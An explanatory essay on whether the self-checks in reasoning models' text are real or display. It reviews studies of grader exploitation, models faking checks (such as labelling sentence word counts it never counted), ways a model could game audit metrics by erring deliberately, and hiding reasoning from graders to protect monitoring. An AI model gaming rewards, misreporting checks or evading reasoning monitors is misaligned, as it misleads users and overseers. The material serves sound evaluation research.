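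On ten science and medical benchmarks, the 9-billion-parameter model's average rose from 64.6 to 67.6 percent. Training it only on correct answers gave 65.0 percent. The smaller model gained 1.7 points. Scores for knowledge and regulation also rose, by 17.2 and 10.7 points, on tasks with long documents that were not part of the training. But the grader that measured these two gains had also supplied the reward, so some of the increase may reflect text written to suit that grader.

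The accuracy gains are harder to explain as the model merely appearing to reason well. When the researchers removed the reward for correctness and kept those for listing facts and following a plan, the larger model still averaged 66.5 percent on one set of science benchmarks, compared with 63.8 before training and 67.6 with the full reward. Those behaviors therefore seem to have helped the model reach right answers.

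A model could still earn part of the reward through display. The formula doesn't penalize irrelevant facts, so a long list of textbook facts gets full marks for knowledge if it happens to include the required ones. If a problem requires five facts, a model that lists three and then pretends to recall the other two gets the same score as one that lists all five at once. Still, the model has to produce the right facts, which is harder than writing "I may be missing something".

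The regulation score is easier to satisfy without any self-assessment, because a vague plan such as "identify the key facts, then apply them" is easy to follow. The score also rewards carrying out a plan, while control in Nelson and Narens's sense includes abandoning a plan that is failing. A model that detects that its method is wrong and switches to a better one could lose points for inconsistency.

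Only the correctness score depends on the final answer, and it makes up a third of the maximum. A response with a wrong answer, a complete list of facts and a faithfully executed plan earns 2 points, while one with a right answer, half the facts and a loosely followed plan might earn 1.9 (0.5 + 0.4 + 1). Chen and colleagues' main experiments do not test whether changing the stated knowledge or plan would change the answer. Such a test would show whether the model uses those statements to reach its answer.

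### Would people make the same mistakes?

Learned graders have accepted a colon as the solution to a geometry problem and given full marks to "Happy Birthday." The second error came from a grader that scores a text before processing all of it. People who read the whole response should catch both errors.

Changing the grader probably wouldn't stop models from splitting and merging steps, because these tactics exploit the way developers combine the scores. Even if people judged every step perfectly, a model rewarded for its share of correct steps could increase its reward by splitting those steps. A scoring guide that gives a point for each sign of self-checking would have the same flaw.

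It is less clear whether the formulaic assurances that fooled Rentschler and Roberts's grader would also fool people. People can check school arithmetic, so they would probably notice that 18 − 18 + 12 is a strange way to find what Danny still needs to spend. On harder material, however, Wen's readers accepted invented evidence. None of the experiments that trained models against these graders had people score the texts that exploited them, so the experiments do not show how many of those texts would have fooled a human rater.

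People also judge far fewer responses than a learned grader does, which gives a model far fewer chances to find what they overlook. In Cheng and colleagues' main runs, each update used eight responses to each of 64 problems, so 500 updates required scores for 256,000 responses. A person who marked 20 an hour would need more than six years of full-time work to score them all. Even the run that collapsed after 25 updates had produced 12,800 responses by then.

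But when developers train on human ratings, a learned grader fitted to those ratings makes nearly all of these judgements. It can exaggerate raters' mild preferences, as reward models did with hedged answers, and it may accept unfamiliar texts that no rater would. A model trained with such a grader could therefore learn to produce reflection that people would recognise as shallow, if anyone read it during training.

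## Reflection in models rewarded only for correct answers

The graders in those experiments scored what models wrote before answering, while outcome reward depends only on the final answer. R1's empty double-checks suggest that shallow reflection can arise without ratings, and studies of other reasoning models show how common it is and what might cause it.

Few reasoning models are trained only with rewards for correct answers. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Theater* that DeepSeek trained R1 on a compound reward. Many smaller reasoning models learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning texts, a method called distillation.

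### How often reflection changes an answer

*First Try Matters* covers eight reasoning models of 7 to 685 billion parameters, some trained with reinforcement learning and others distilled. Each wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics benchmarks, ranging from the fairly easy MATH500 to AIME, a hard American school competition. A language model marked every line of reasoning that stated a possible final answer. The study counted everything after the first such line as reflection, whatever its wording. People checked 426 of the marked answers and accepted 94 percent. The method leaves out any doubt that a model raises and settles before its first answer.

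The researchers compared each answer a model stated with its next one. In over 90 percent of cases, the model either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2 percent of cases. Reflection took between 16.8 and 47.8 percent of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2 percent figure understates how useful reflection is, because most first answers were right and left nothing to correct. Comparing accuracy with and without reflection is a better measure. When a small detector stopped Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at its first stated answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. About 19 answers in 100 were wrong without reflection and about 15 with it, so reflection eliminated a net one in five errors. Part of that difference may come from the detector stopping the model too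 early.

The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is poor control in Nelson and Narens's sense. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested prompted reflection. Reflection helped on questions of medium difficulty when most or all of a model's sampled answers were wrong, but it often did harm when half or more were right.

### What training improves

*First Try Matters* also compares two open models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Training improved both models' first answers but barely changed how much their later reflection helped. The smaller model's first answers improved by 7.7 points, while the contribution of its reflection grew by 0.1 points. For the larger model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

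This seems to conflict with the worked model, in which outcome reward acts like a rater who catches every error and gives no bonus for display. Real checking should then beat display by 18 points, but that figure assumes that checks correct 60 percent of errors. In the small models that the same researchers fine-tuned, wrong answers changed to right ones only about 4 to 6 percent of the time. At 5 percent, the advantage of checking falls to 1.5 points, and a better first attempt offers far more reward.

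Reflection can still be valuable as training material. The researchers took correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that stated the right answer more than six times. They cut these solutions off at different statements of the answer, from the first to the sixth, and had the original model finish each one. They then fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on the dataset from each cutoff. Every dataset had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered only 3,405 questions, compared with 6,754 for the one with the least.

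The models trained on the most reflection were 4.05 points more accurate on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per solution. The researchers suggest that the repeated checks show a model in training several ways to solve the same problem. If so, a check that did not improve the original model's answer can still teach another model mathematics, and that model also picks up the habit of checking.

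In the same study, examples of error-fixing did not improve error-fixing. For each of about 6,000 problems, the researchers had one solution that corrected a mistake and one that only confirmed right answers, and they varied the mix. As the share of corrective solutions rose from zero to 100 percent, the Llama model's rate of fixing a wrong answer went from 5.0 to 5.3 percent, and the Qwen model's went from 4.1 to 3.6 percent.

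### Rewarding reflection that corrects errors

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, had more success by training the checking directly. They define superficial reflection as re-evaluation that leads to no meaningful revision or better performance. To measure its opposite, they count phrases such as "wait" and calculate

effective reflection ratio = reflective phrases in correct responses / reflective phrases in all responses

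Suppose six correct responses contain 5 reflection phrases each and four wrong ones contain 20 each. The ratio of phrases in correct responses to all phrases is 30/110, or 0.27. The formula counts every "wait" in a correct response as effective, even one that changed nothing. It also counts a justified doubt as ineffective if the model failed to resolve it. A low ratio can therefore mean that a model expresses more doubt where it is struggling, which would be good monitoring.

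For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the ratio on AIME 2024 was 0.26 and accuracy was 55.6 percent, which implies that wrong responses contained about 3.6 times as many reflective phrases as right ones. The ratio alone does not show whether those phrases were padding or appeared because the problems were hard for the model.

In their first training method, self-critique fine-tuning, the model solves a problem and then criticises its own solution. The researchers keep a critique only if it ends in the right answer, whether or not the original solution was right, and fine-tune the model to write such critiques. Across four benchmarks, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 58.5 to 61.7 percent. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions, with no critiques, raised it to 59.1 percent. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained only half a percentage point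 from self-critique fine-tuning.

The second method adds reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers and good reflection. A learned grader, such as GPT-4o, reads the whole reasoning text, works through the mathematics at each point of reflection, and gives a score from 0 to 10:

| Score | What the reflection does |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Calls a right step wrong, or confirms a wrong one |
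| 3–5 | Repeats the same faulty logic, stays vague, or finds an error without fixing it |
| 6–8 | Finds an error and fixes it |
| 9–10 | Verifies the answer by a different method, or breaks out of a loop |

This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 65.1 percent. On AIME 2024, the effective reflection ratio rose to 0.50 and accuracy rose to 63.1 percent. The average wrong response therefore now contained about 1.7 times as many reflective phrases as the average right one.

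A separate test gives better evidence that the checking improved, because it counts both the wrong answers the model corrected and the right answers it made wrong. Versions of the model criticised and revised another model's answers to the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Seven of those answers were right to begin with. The original version corrected one wrong answer and made two right ones wrong. After self-critique fine-tuning, it corrected four and made one wrong, and after reinforcement learning, it corrected nine and made one wrong. The figures are rough because there were so few problems, and the later versions may have corrected more answers because they were better at solving the problems from scratch, not because they were better at checking.

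Wang, Song and colleagues also tested each reward separately on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stalled at about 42 to 44 percent with either reward alone and peaked near 49 percent with both. Rating reflection therefore improved accuracy beyond what outcome reward achieved alone. The rating depended on whether the check was correct, which a rater cannot judge without reworking the mathematics. The grader was a model, so the experiment does not show that human ratings would have the same effect.

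### Text written after the answer has settled

Several 2026 studies trace when a model reaches its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions. They cut off the reasoning text after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. Google's Gemma 4 often reached that point after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning text, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. Much of the remaining text was hedging and rechecking that barely affected the answer.

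Any reasoning after a model last changes its answer leaves that answer unchanged by definition. This would include a genuine check that finds no errors, so the reason to doubt the rechecking is how much of it there is.

Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions. Altering 20 percent of the numbers after the commitment point left the answer unchanged in 95 percent of runs, compared with 61 percent for numbers before it. When they altered 50 percent, the figures were 72 and 27 percent. Keeping the same answer was easier when the later numbers were altered, because the model still had its intact earlier work to rely on, whereas in the other condition it had no text after the altered numbers. But altering the later numbers still changed some answers, so the model does use its checks, even though the checks it normally writes give it no reason to change its answer.

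Before the commitment point, the models were still working out the answer, often favouring one with some confidence and then dropping it for another. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) supports this with a test in which a model was given longer and longer parts of a correct solution. The right answer was available less than 5 percent of the time early on and emerged gradually. Once a solution was complete, however, models tended to read off the stated answer instead of retracing the steps. That could explain why so many double-checks confirm the original answer, since a model rechecking its work has already written that answer down.

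The difficulty of the question also matters. Boppana and colleagues trained a probe to predict a model's final answer from its activations while it was still reasoning. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer from the start, long before a model reading the text could. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed above 90 percent. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the model reading the text improved together, which suggests that R1 was working out the answer as it wrote.

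Even on the general-knowledge questions, R1 expressed second thoughts about twice as often when its activations indicated uncertainty. In 215 of 522 reasoning texts, the probe was at least 90 percent confident throughout. These texts contained 2.0 reconsiderations, sudden realisations or reversals per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. This is a sign of monitoring, although the probe measures how settled the answer is, not whether it is right. Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations sometimes followed a shift in confidence and sometimes came before it.

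### When more reflection goes with more accuracy

Researchers can also turn reflection up and down. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, compared a model's activations just before it wrote "wait" with its activations at similar points where no reflection followed. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, which they could strengthen or weaken while the model was solving a problem. They also tried forcing models to continue by adding the word "wait". The results on MATH500, with average length in tokens in brackets, were:

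| Model | Unchanged | "Wait" added | Direction strengthened | Direction weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8% (1,294) | 46.0% (3,986) | 56.8% (2,671) | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% (1,613) | 40.1% (3,771) | 57.7% (2,887) | – |
| Qwen 7B distilled from R1 | 92.7% (3,585) | 93.1% (7,111) | 93.5% (8,959) | 91.2% (2,439) |

Strengthening the direction raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points in the two models without reasoning training. Adding "wait" made the texts longer but raised accuracy much less or lowered it, so neither the word nor the length can explain the improvement. The direction may do more than trigger reflection. For instance, it may make the model work in smaller steps, which could raise accuracy on its own.

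The distilled model already reflected in nearly every solution. Strengthening the direction made it write two and a half times as much text but raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. Weakening the direction cut the text by about a third and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. In a smaller distilled model, strengthening the direction too much lowered accuracy. More reflection seems to help models that do little of it, with gains that shrink quickly as reflection increases.

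Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, observed reflection and accuracy rising together during training. Their reward came from a learned grader that estimates, for each step, the risk that the reasoning goes wrong there, provided the earlier steps were sound:

reward for a step = log(1 − risk of going wrong at that step)

If three steps carry risks of 1, 2 and 50 percent, the estimated chance of a right final answer is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.5, or about 49 percent, and the rewards add up to the logarithm of that chance. A "let me double-check" that carries no risk earns log(1), or zero. Padding therefore cannot raise the total, whereas it could in the experiments where models earned credit for easy opening steps.

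As training went on, phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" became more frequent per 1,000 tokens, and accuracy on MATH500 rose with them. With two other step graders, the phrases hardly increased and accuracy collapsed. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of more meaningful reasoning, but the counts do not show that the phrases had any effect. Training could have improved the model's mathematics and separately made it write "let's check" more often. The collapsing models had begun to repeat themselves, so their low counts are weak evidence about reflection. The reward that increased the phrases also scored the reasoning text, so the result does not show what rewarding only correct answers would do.

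### Why empty checks persist without raters

Models probably learn reflective phrases such as "wait" by imitation. Zhu and colleagues found reflection in 0.6 percent of solutions by Qwen2.5 1.5B, a model trained only to predict text. When it had to continue its distilled counterpart's reasoning from just before a "wait", it reflected in 18.6 percent of cases. The distilled model reflected in almost 100 percent, so imitation of human text cannot explain how common reflection is in reasoning models. In distilled models, imitation of other models could explain the rest. In models trained with reinforcement learning, something in the reward has to maintain the habit.

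Extra computation could also explain the reflective text. Each token gives a model another round of processing before it answers, and the long stretches of work before the commitment point improve answers. But this explanation fits the text after that point poorly, because the answer has stopped changing by then. Adding "wait" improves answers only slightly, which also suggests that extra tokens help little unless the model uses them to try something new.

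Confirmation can be useful even if it rarely changes an answer. Suppose a check takes 1,000 tokens and turns a net two answers in 100 from wrong to right. It raises the average outcome reward by 0.02, so training favours it, although at least nine checks in ten may change nothing. *First Try Matters* reports gains of about this size, from 1.4 to 3.5 points. But if models checked only because it improves accuracy, they would check more where they are more likely to be wrong. R1 does this within one set of questions, but across benchmarks the models reflected most on the easiest problems. The later text may also have uses that accuracy does not measure, such as adjusting the model's confidence and preparing for follow-up questions, which Scalena and colleagues mention but did not test.

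Useless checks persist alongside useful ones because training does not penalise length. Boppana and colleagues argue that outcome reward usually favours relevant, well-supported text, because such text leads to right answers, but does not reward a model for being brief or for saying early that it has settled on an answer. Reinforcement learning strengthens every part of a successful solution, including any useless checks. If these checks are equally common in right and wrong solutions to the same problem, training leaves them as frequent as they were before.

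A length penalty would remove many unnecessary checks but also some useful ones, since it is hard to predict whether a check will help before the model makes it. *First Try Matters* tested a milder form of early stopping, in which a second small model predicted from the question alone whether further reflection was likely to help. With this method, Qwen3-8B used 24.5 percent fewer tokens and lost 2.9 points of accuracy. When it always stopped at the first answer, it used 29.9 percent fewer tokens and lost 3.8 points.

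The likeliest explanation for most empty checks seems to be that models imitate checks in their training text and aren't penalized for length. A check occasionally corrects a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers can preserve the habit. A reasoning model may therefore write empty checks before anyone has rated it. Researchers would need a second copy of the model, trained for as long on correct answers alone, to separate the checks that raters encouraged from those that were already there.

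## Tests that tell working reflection from display

Comparing the model with a second copy trained only on correct answers would show which checks the ratings had added, but not whether those checks do anything. To test that, researchers can alter the reflection, compare it with the model's actual errors, plant errors for the model to find, give raters better information, or examine the model's activations, though each of these methods can mislead.

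### Tampering with the reflective passage

Researchers can delete, replace or corrupt a reflective passage and see whether the final answer changes. Lanham and colleagues used early versions of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), where they cut a model's reasoning short or altered it before the model answered. If none of these changes affects the answer, the passage probably contributed little to it.

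Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, turned this idea into a score for each step. They slightly alter the numbers in a step, add the cue "The final result is", and measure the model's confidence in the answer it originally reached. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

necessity = confidence with the step intact − confidence with it altered, when earlier steps are intact

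sufficiency = the same difference, when earlier steps are altered

true-thinking score = (size of necessity + size of sufficiency) / 2

The second measurement helps identify real checks that find no errors. Suppose a model calculates that 17 times 24 is 408, then confirms it by another method. With its earlier work intact, its confidence in 408 might be 98 percent if the check is intact and 96 percent if the check is altered. Necessity is then only 0.02, which by itself would make the check look useless. With the earlier work altered, confidence might be 70 percent if the check is intact and 10 percent if it is altered. Sufficiency is then 0.60, and the score is 0.31.

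Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps written by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35 percent for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one example, a model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and verified the result. The researchers changed 1/(cos x sin x) in the verification to 4/(cos x sin x), among other things, and still classed the step as decorative.

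The scores seem to identify steps that a model can do without. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened solutions. Its reasoning on MATH fell by a third, from 732 to 488 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 88 percent. The paper's abstract, however, gives the reduction as 66 percent.

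A high score shows that the model used a passage, but not that the passage checked anything. If the earlier steps are corrupted and the "check" only repeats that the answer is 408, the model can copy the number from there. Researchers can guard against this by removing the repeated answer and leaving the rest of the check. A check that makes a right answer wrong can also score as high as one that corrects a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues designed the score this way because they wanted to know whether the model used a step, even if the step didn't help.

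Low scores can also mislead, because a model may have two valid checks and need only one, so altering either one alone changes nothing. A phrase like "let me double-check" has no numbers to alter, so researchers have to delete it or replace it with neutral text of the same length. To rule out random variation, Levy and colleagues turned off random sampling, so that only the missing sentence could change what the model wrote next, and left out borderline cases in which the new sentence differed only somewhat from the old one.

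### Comparing doubt with errors

Tampering with a model's reflection shows whether the reflection affects the answer. Expressed doubt can be useful even when it doesn't change the answer, if it warns the user which answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers can test this by asking questions with known answers and comparing the model's stated confidence with its accuracy.

The expected calibration error measures whether confidence is at the right level overall. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and calculate

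expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin × gap between average confidence and share right)

If a model gives half its answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 80 percent of those right, and gives the other half with 60 percent confidence and gets 60 percent right, its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.05.

The area under the type-2 curve measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists call answering a type-1 task and judging one's own answer a type-2 task. For each confidence threshold, the curve plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. As Steyvers and Peters explain, the area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence gives 0.5 and perfect separation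 gives 1. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 0.778 on multiple-choice questions even though it was overconfident.

When a model either expresses doubt or doesn't, and ties count as half, the area has a simple formula:

area = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers doubted − share of right answers doubted) / 2

The difference in brackets is Cacioli's withdraw delta, computed from doubts instead of withdrawals. An area near 0.5 is a sign of shallow reflection, no matter how much doubt the model expresses.

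Mixing easy and hard questions can inflate the area. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 40 of 100 hard ones, and expresses doubt on every hard question and no easy one. It doubts 60 of its 70 wrong answers and 40 of its 130 right ones, which gives an area of 0.77, about the same as GPT-3.5's. But within each group the area is exactly 0.5, because the model's doubt depends only on the type of question. This doubt is still somewhat useful, but it comes from recognising hard questions, not from examining the answers. Researchers should therefore also calculate the area among questions of similar difficulty.

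Comparing models of different ability causes another problem, because a stronger model may find its errors easier to recognise. In their survey of metacognition, Liu and colleagues describe a correction from psychology called the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

d′ measures how well the model distinguishes right options from wrong ones when it answers, and meta-d′ measures how well its confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. A meta-d′/d′ ratio of 1 means confidence uses all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means some of it is lost. The method usually needs a fixed set of options, so it is hard to apply to essays or advice. Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that long reasoning can improve a model's answers while making its confidence less informative, so accuracy can't be used to measure error-tracking. Since confidence on unfamiliar topics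 tends to follow consistency, a good result on one subject may not hold for another.

### Planting errors

Researchers can also insert errors on purpose. They take a correct draft, change one step (for example, to 17 × 4 = 58), carry the mistake through to the answer, and let the model continue with its usual check. They also have the model check unaltered drafts. A working check finds the error in many of the altered drafts and rarely reports one in the others. If a model reports a mistake in 60 percent of both, it isn't checking. The model should also have to identify the wrong step, since "there may be an error somewhere" will often be true by luck.

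In a related test, Zhao and colleagues altered numbers in a model's earlier steps and left the correct self-check that followed intact. The model sometimes followed the check and recovered the right answer, and sometimes ignored it and gave a wrong one. The test shows whether a model uses a correct check it already has, which is easier than writing one.

Tests with planted errors can overstate how well a model finds its own mistakes, because clumsy errors stand out. They can also understate it, because a model may detect a flaw without stating it. A more realistic test uses problems that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others. Researchers can give the model one of its failed attempts and see whether it finds the mistake. These errors are the model's own, but the selection leaves out problems it always gets wrong, where its blind spots are likely to be worst.

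### Giving raters the facts and more time

In one test, two groups of people rate the same replies without knowing which version of the model wrote them. One group sees what ordinary raters see and works at their speed. The other also has the right answer, a worked solution and as much time as it needs. If training raises the first group's ratings but not the second's, the model has probably learned something that only looks good. The change in the gap between the two groups' ratings matters more than the size of the gap, because informed raters may be stricter with every reply.

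In an experiment reported in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI deliberately trained a model on rewards from a weak learned grader that the model could exploit. The model's accuracy rose according to that grader but fell according to a stronger learned grader.

Time alone may not help human raters, since it did not help those in the study by Levy and colleagues. Raters who know an answer is wrong may also mark down the reflection beside it, even if that reflection correctly expressed doubt. Researchers can reduce this bias by asking narrower questions, such as whether the check redoes the calculation and whether the stated doubt fits the result. But even well-informed raters can't see whether the model used what it wrote, and nobody yet has the facts needed to judge advice about the future.

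### Reading the activations

Researchers can use a probe to test whether a model has information about its errors that its reflection leaves out. They train the probe on answers they know to be right or wrong, then apply it to new ones. If it flags many errors in replies presented as fully checked, the reflection is leaving out useful information about those errors.

There is some evidence that such information exists. Liu and colleagues describe studies that look for differences between right and wrong answers in activations, attention and output probabilities. They also describe a study in which a probe improved decisions about when to use a tool, but an outside system made those decisions, so the study doesn't show that the model could use the information by itself. They report that models have particular trouble predicting difficulty on hard or unfamiliar material.

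Researchers get stronger evidence by changing a model's activations. Zhao and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on low-scoring steps from its average on high-scoring ones. Adding the resulting direction to a step should make the model use that step, and subtracting it should make the model disregard the step. They tested the first effect on corrupted steps that a model had ignored. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, adding the direction made the model follow the errors, turning right answers into wrong ones in 55.0 percent of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4.0 percent for a random direction.

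Applying the same direction to a model's own correct but unused checks recovered, at best, about 51 percent of the answers the model had got wrong by ignoring those checks. So some decorative checks contain sound work that the model fails to use.

Other results were weaker. On the same competition problems, subtracting the direction led a Nemotron model to ignore a misleading step in 54.5 percent of cases, but subtracting a random direction did so in 45.5 percent, so most of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way. The figures also come from the layer where each method worked best. Zhao and colleagues present the direction as proof that such control is possible and expect others to find better ones.

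A probe may learn to recognise hard topics instead of errors, so researchers should test it on new subjects and compare it with a predictor that is given only the question. If a probe finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that there was nothing to find, as with Wen's misleading programs.

### An audit of 200 problems

Suppose a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its reflection, then uses 200 new problems with known answers to audit the versions from before and after training. All the figures are invented. For simplicity, both versions get 140 first answers right and 60 wrong. The auditors also prepare 100 drafts with a planted error and 100 without one.

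| What the auditors counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers doubted | 24 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Right first answers doubted | 28 of 140 | 77 of 140 |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 9 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Right first answers spoiled | 4 of 140 | 5 of 140 |
| Final answers changed by corrupting the check | 24 of 200 | 25 of 200 |
| Planted errors located | 30 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
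| Errors invented in sound drafts | 12 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

Raters also compare the two versions' reflections on each problem. For calibration, suppose the model states 60 percent confidence when it expresses doubt and 90 percent otherwise.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won, quick raters | 33% | 67% |
| Comparisons won, informed raters | 48% | 52% |
| Area under the type-2 curve, stated doubt | 0.60 | 0.60 |
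| Area under the type-2 curve, probe | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Share corrected minus share spoiled | 12.1 points | 13.1 points |
| Final answers right | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Quick raters clearly preferred the trained model, choosing it in 134 of 200 comparisons (67%, with a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points). Informed raters chose it in 104, which is consistent with no preference.

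After training, the model expressed doubt more than twice as often, but the rate rose by 35 percentage points on both right and wrong answers, so its doubt was no better at separating them. The share of doubted answers that were wrong fell from 46 to 37 percent. The model corrected one more answer than before but also made one more correct answer wrong, so the number it got right did not change. It also reported twice as many nonexistent errors in correct drafts. Both before and after training, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's words did, so training left unused some information that could have improved the reflection.

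Only calibration improved. The model was overconfident at first, so any kind of added doubt would have brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy. Its average confidence fell from 82 to 72 percent, while 70 percent of its first answers were right. A developer who reported only calibration error could claim that training on ratings had halved it. Users would benefit from trusting the model less overall, but they would be no better at picking out which answers to distrust.

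The most likely explanation is that the model learned from the ratings to express more doubt but not to find more errors. But 60 wrong answers are too few to rule out a moderate improvement. The margin of error on the change in the correction rate is about 13 points, so the true rate could have risen from 15 to nearly 30 percent. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 400 wrong answers, or nearly 1,400 problems at this error rate.

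The audit also needs the second copy of the model. If that copy expressed doubt about as often as the rated model, the ratings would not explain the increase.

### Why a test loses value once training uses it

The audit is informative because the developer did not train the model on its results. If the developer started rewarding a larger area under the type-2 curve, the model could increase the area either by getting better at recognising its errors or by making its errors easier to recognise. Before training, it doubted 52 answers, 28 of which were right. If it learned to answer all 52 of those questions wrongly and still doubted those answers, it would have 88 wrong answers and would doubt 59 percent of them and none of its right answers. The area would rise from 0.60 to 0.80, while the share of right first answers would fall from 70 to 56 percent.

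Rewarding a model when tampering with its checks has a large effect creates a different loophole. The model could leave a necessary number out of its working and supply it in a passage labelled as a check. Corrupting that passage would then change the answer, even though the model had checked nothing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their score could be used as a reward for removing steps with little effect, but leave this to future work. Such training might well reduce padding, but a high score would then be weaker evidence that the remaining checks were real. Likewise, a model trained to satisfy a probe could change its activations in ways the probe doesn't detect.

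Measures tied to correct answers are harder to exploit. For example, if training rewarded correct answers along with the area, a model would lose reward for making deliberate mistakes. But it might learn to pass only on the kinds of question the test covers. Developers also make the test less informative when they use audit scores to choose which version to release. They need to set aside some problems, and preferably a whole test, for a final measurement that affects neither training nor the choice of version.

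### Confessions

OpenAI has tried rewarding self-reports separately from answers. It trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer, in response to a separate request. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores only the confession, for completeness, accuracy and coverage of uncertainties. That score has no effect on the reward for the main answer, so admitting a fault does not reduce that reward.

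In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had counted. The first sentence, labelled 12, has 11 words. These labels are very close to shallow reflection because they display a check with a false result. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

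OpenAI reports an average false negative rate of 4.4 percent across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, where a false negative is a case in which the model broke an instruction and then did not confess. If the rate is a share of all cases, the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. It would be about 9 percent if the model broke instructions in half of all cases, and 22 percent if it did so in a fifth of them.

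In the experiment with the weaker grader, the same weak model scored both the answers and the confessions, so the model being trained could exploit either reward. It learned to exploit the reward for answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that a grader will accept. This result is important evidence against assuming that training on ratings always turns self-reports into display.

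These results may not apply to ratings of reflection. The graders were models, and they scored specific claims about compliance, which are easier to verify than whether a model sounds thoughtful. OpenAI used relatively little data and computation, and doesn't know whether the honesty would survive more training. A reward for covering uncertainties could also encourage long lists of doubts. Nearly all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes that the model had not recognised. Confessions can therefore reveal faults that a model recognises, but not, for example, a multiplication error that it repeats without detecting.

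Confessions also reveal bad behaviour without preventing it, and raters may still prefer a smooth display in the main answer.

### Keeping reasoning text out of the reward

Developers can also avoid rewarding displays of reflection in the reasoning text by hiding that text from graders. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before frontier training runs continue, and included early guidelines for reinforcement learning. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is meant to keep models from learning to evade systems that monitor the reasoning for misbehaviour. Training pressure on reasoning text can make it less informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*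 (2025) points out that reasoning text not under such pressure may contain information that models are rewarded for keeping out of their answers.

The rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI reported that graders had read the reasoning text in some of the training for its recent models. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not made the reasoning harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

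Hiding the reasoning text from graders rules out methods such as Wang, Song and colleagues' reward for sound checks. Models can also still learn shallow reflection through imitation or from raters' preferences about any reflection in the reply itself. But developers can still tamper with the checks in the reasoning text and plant errors in it, and they can trust the results more because no grader has rewarded the model for how that text looks.
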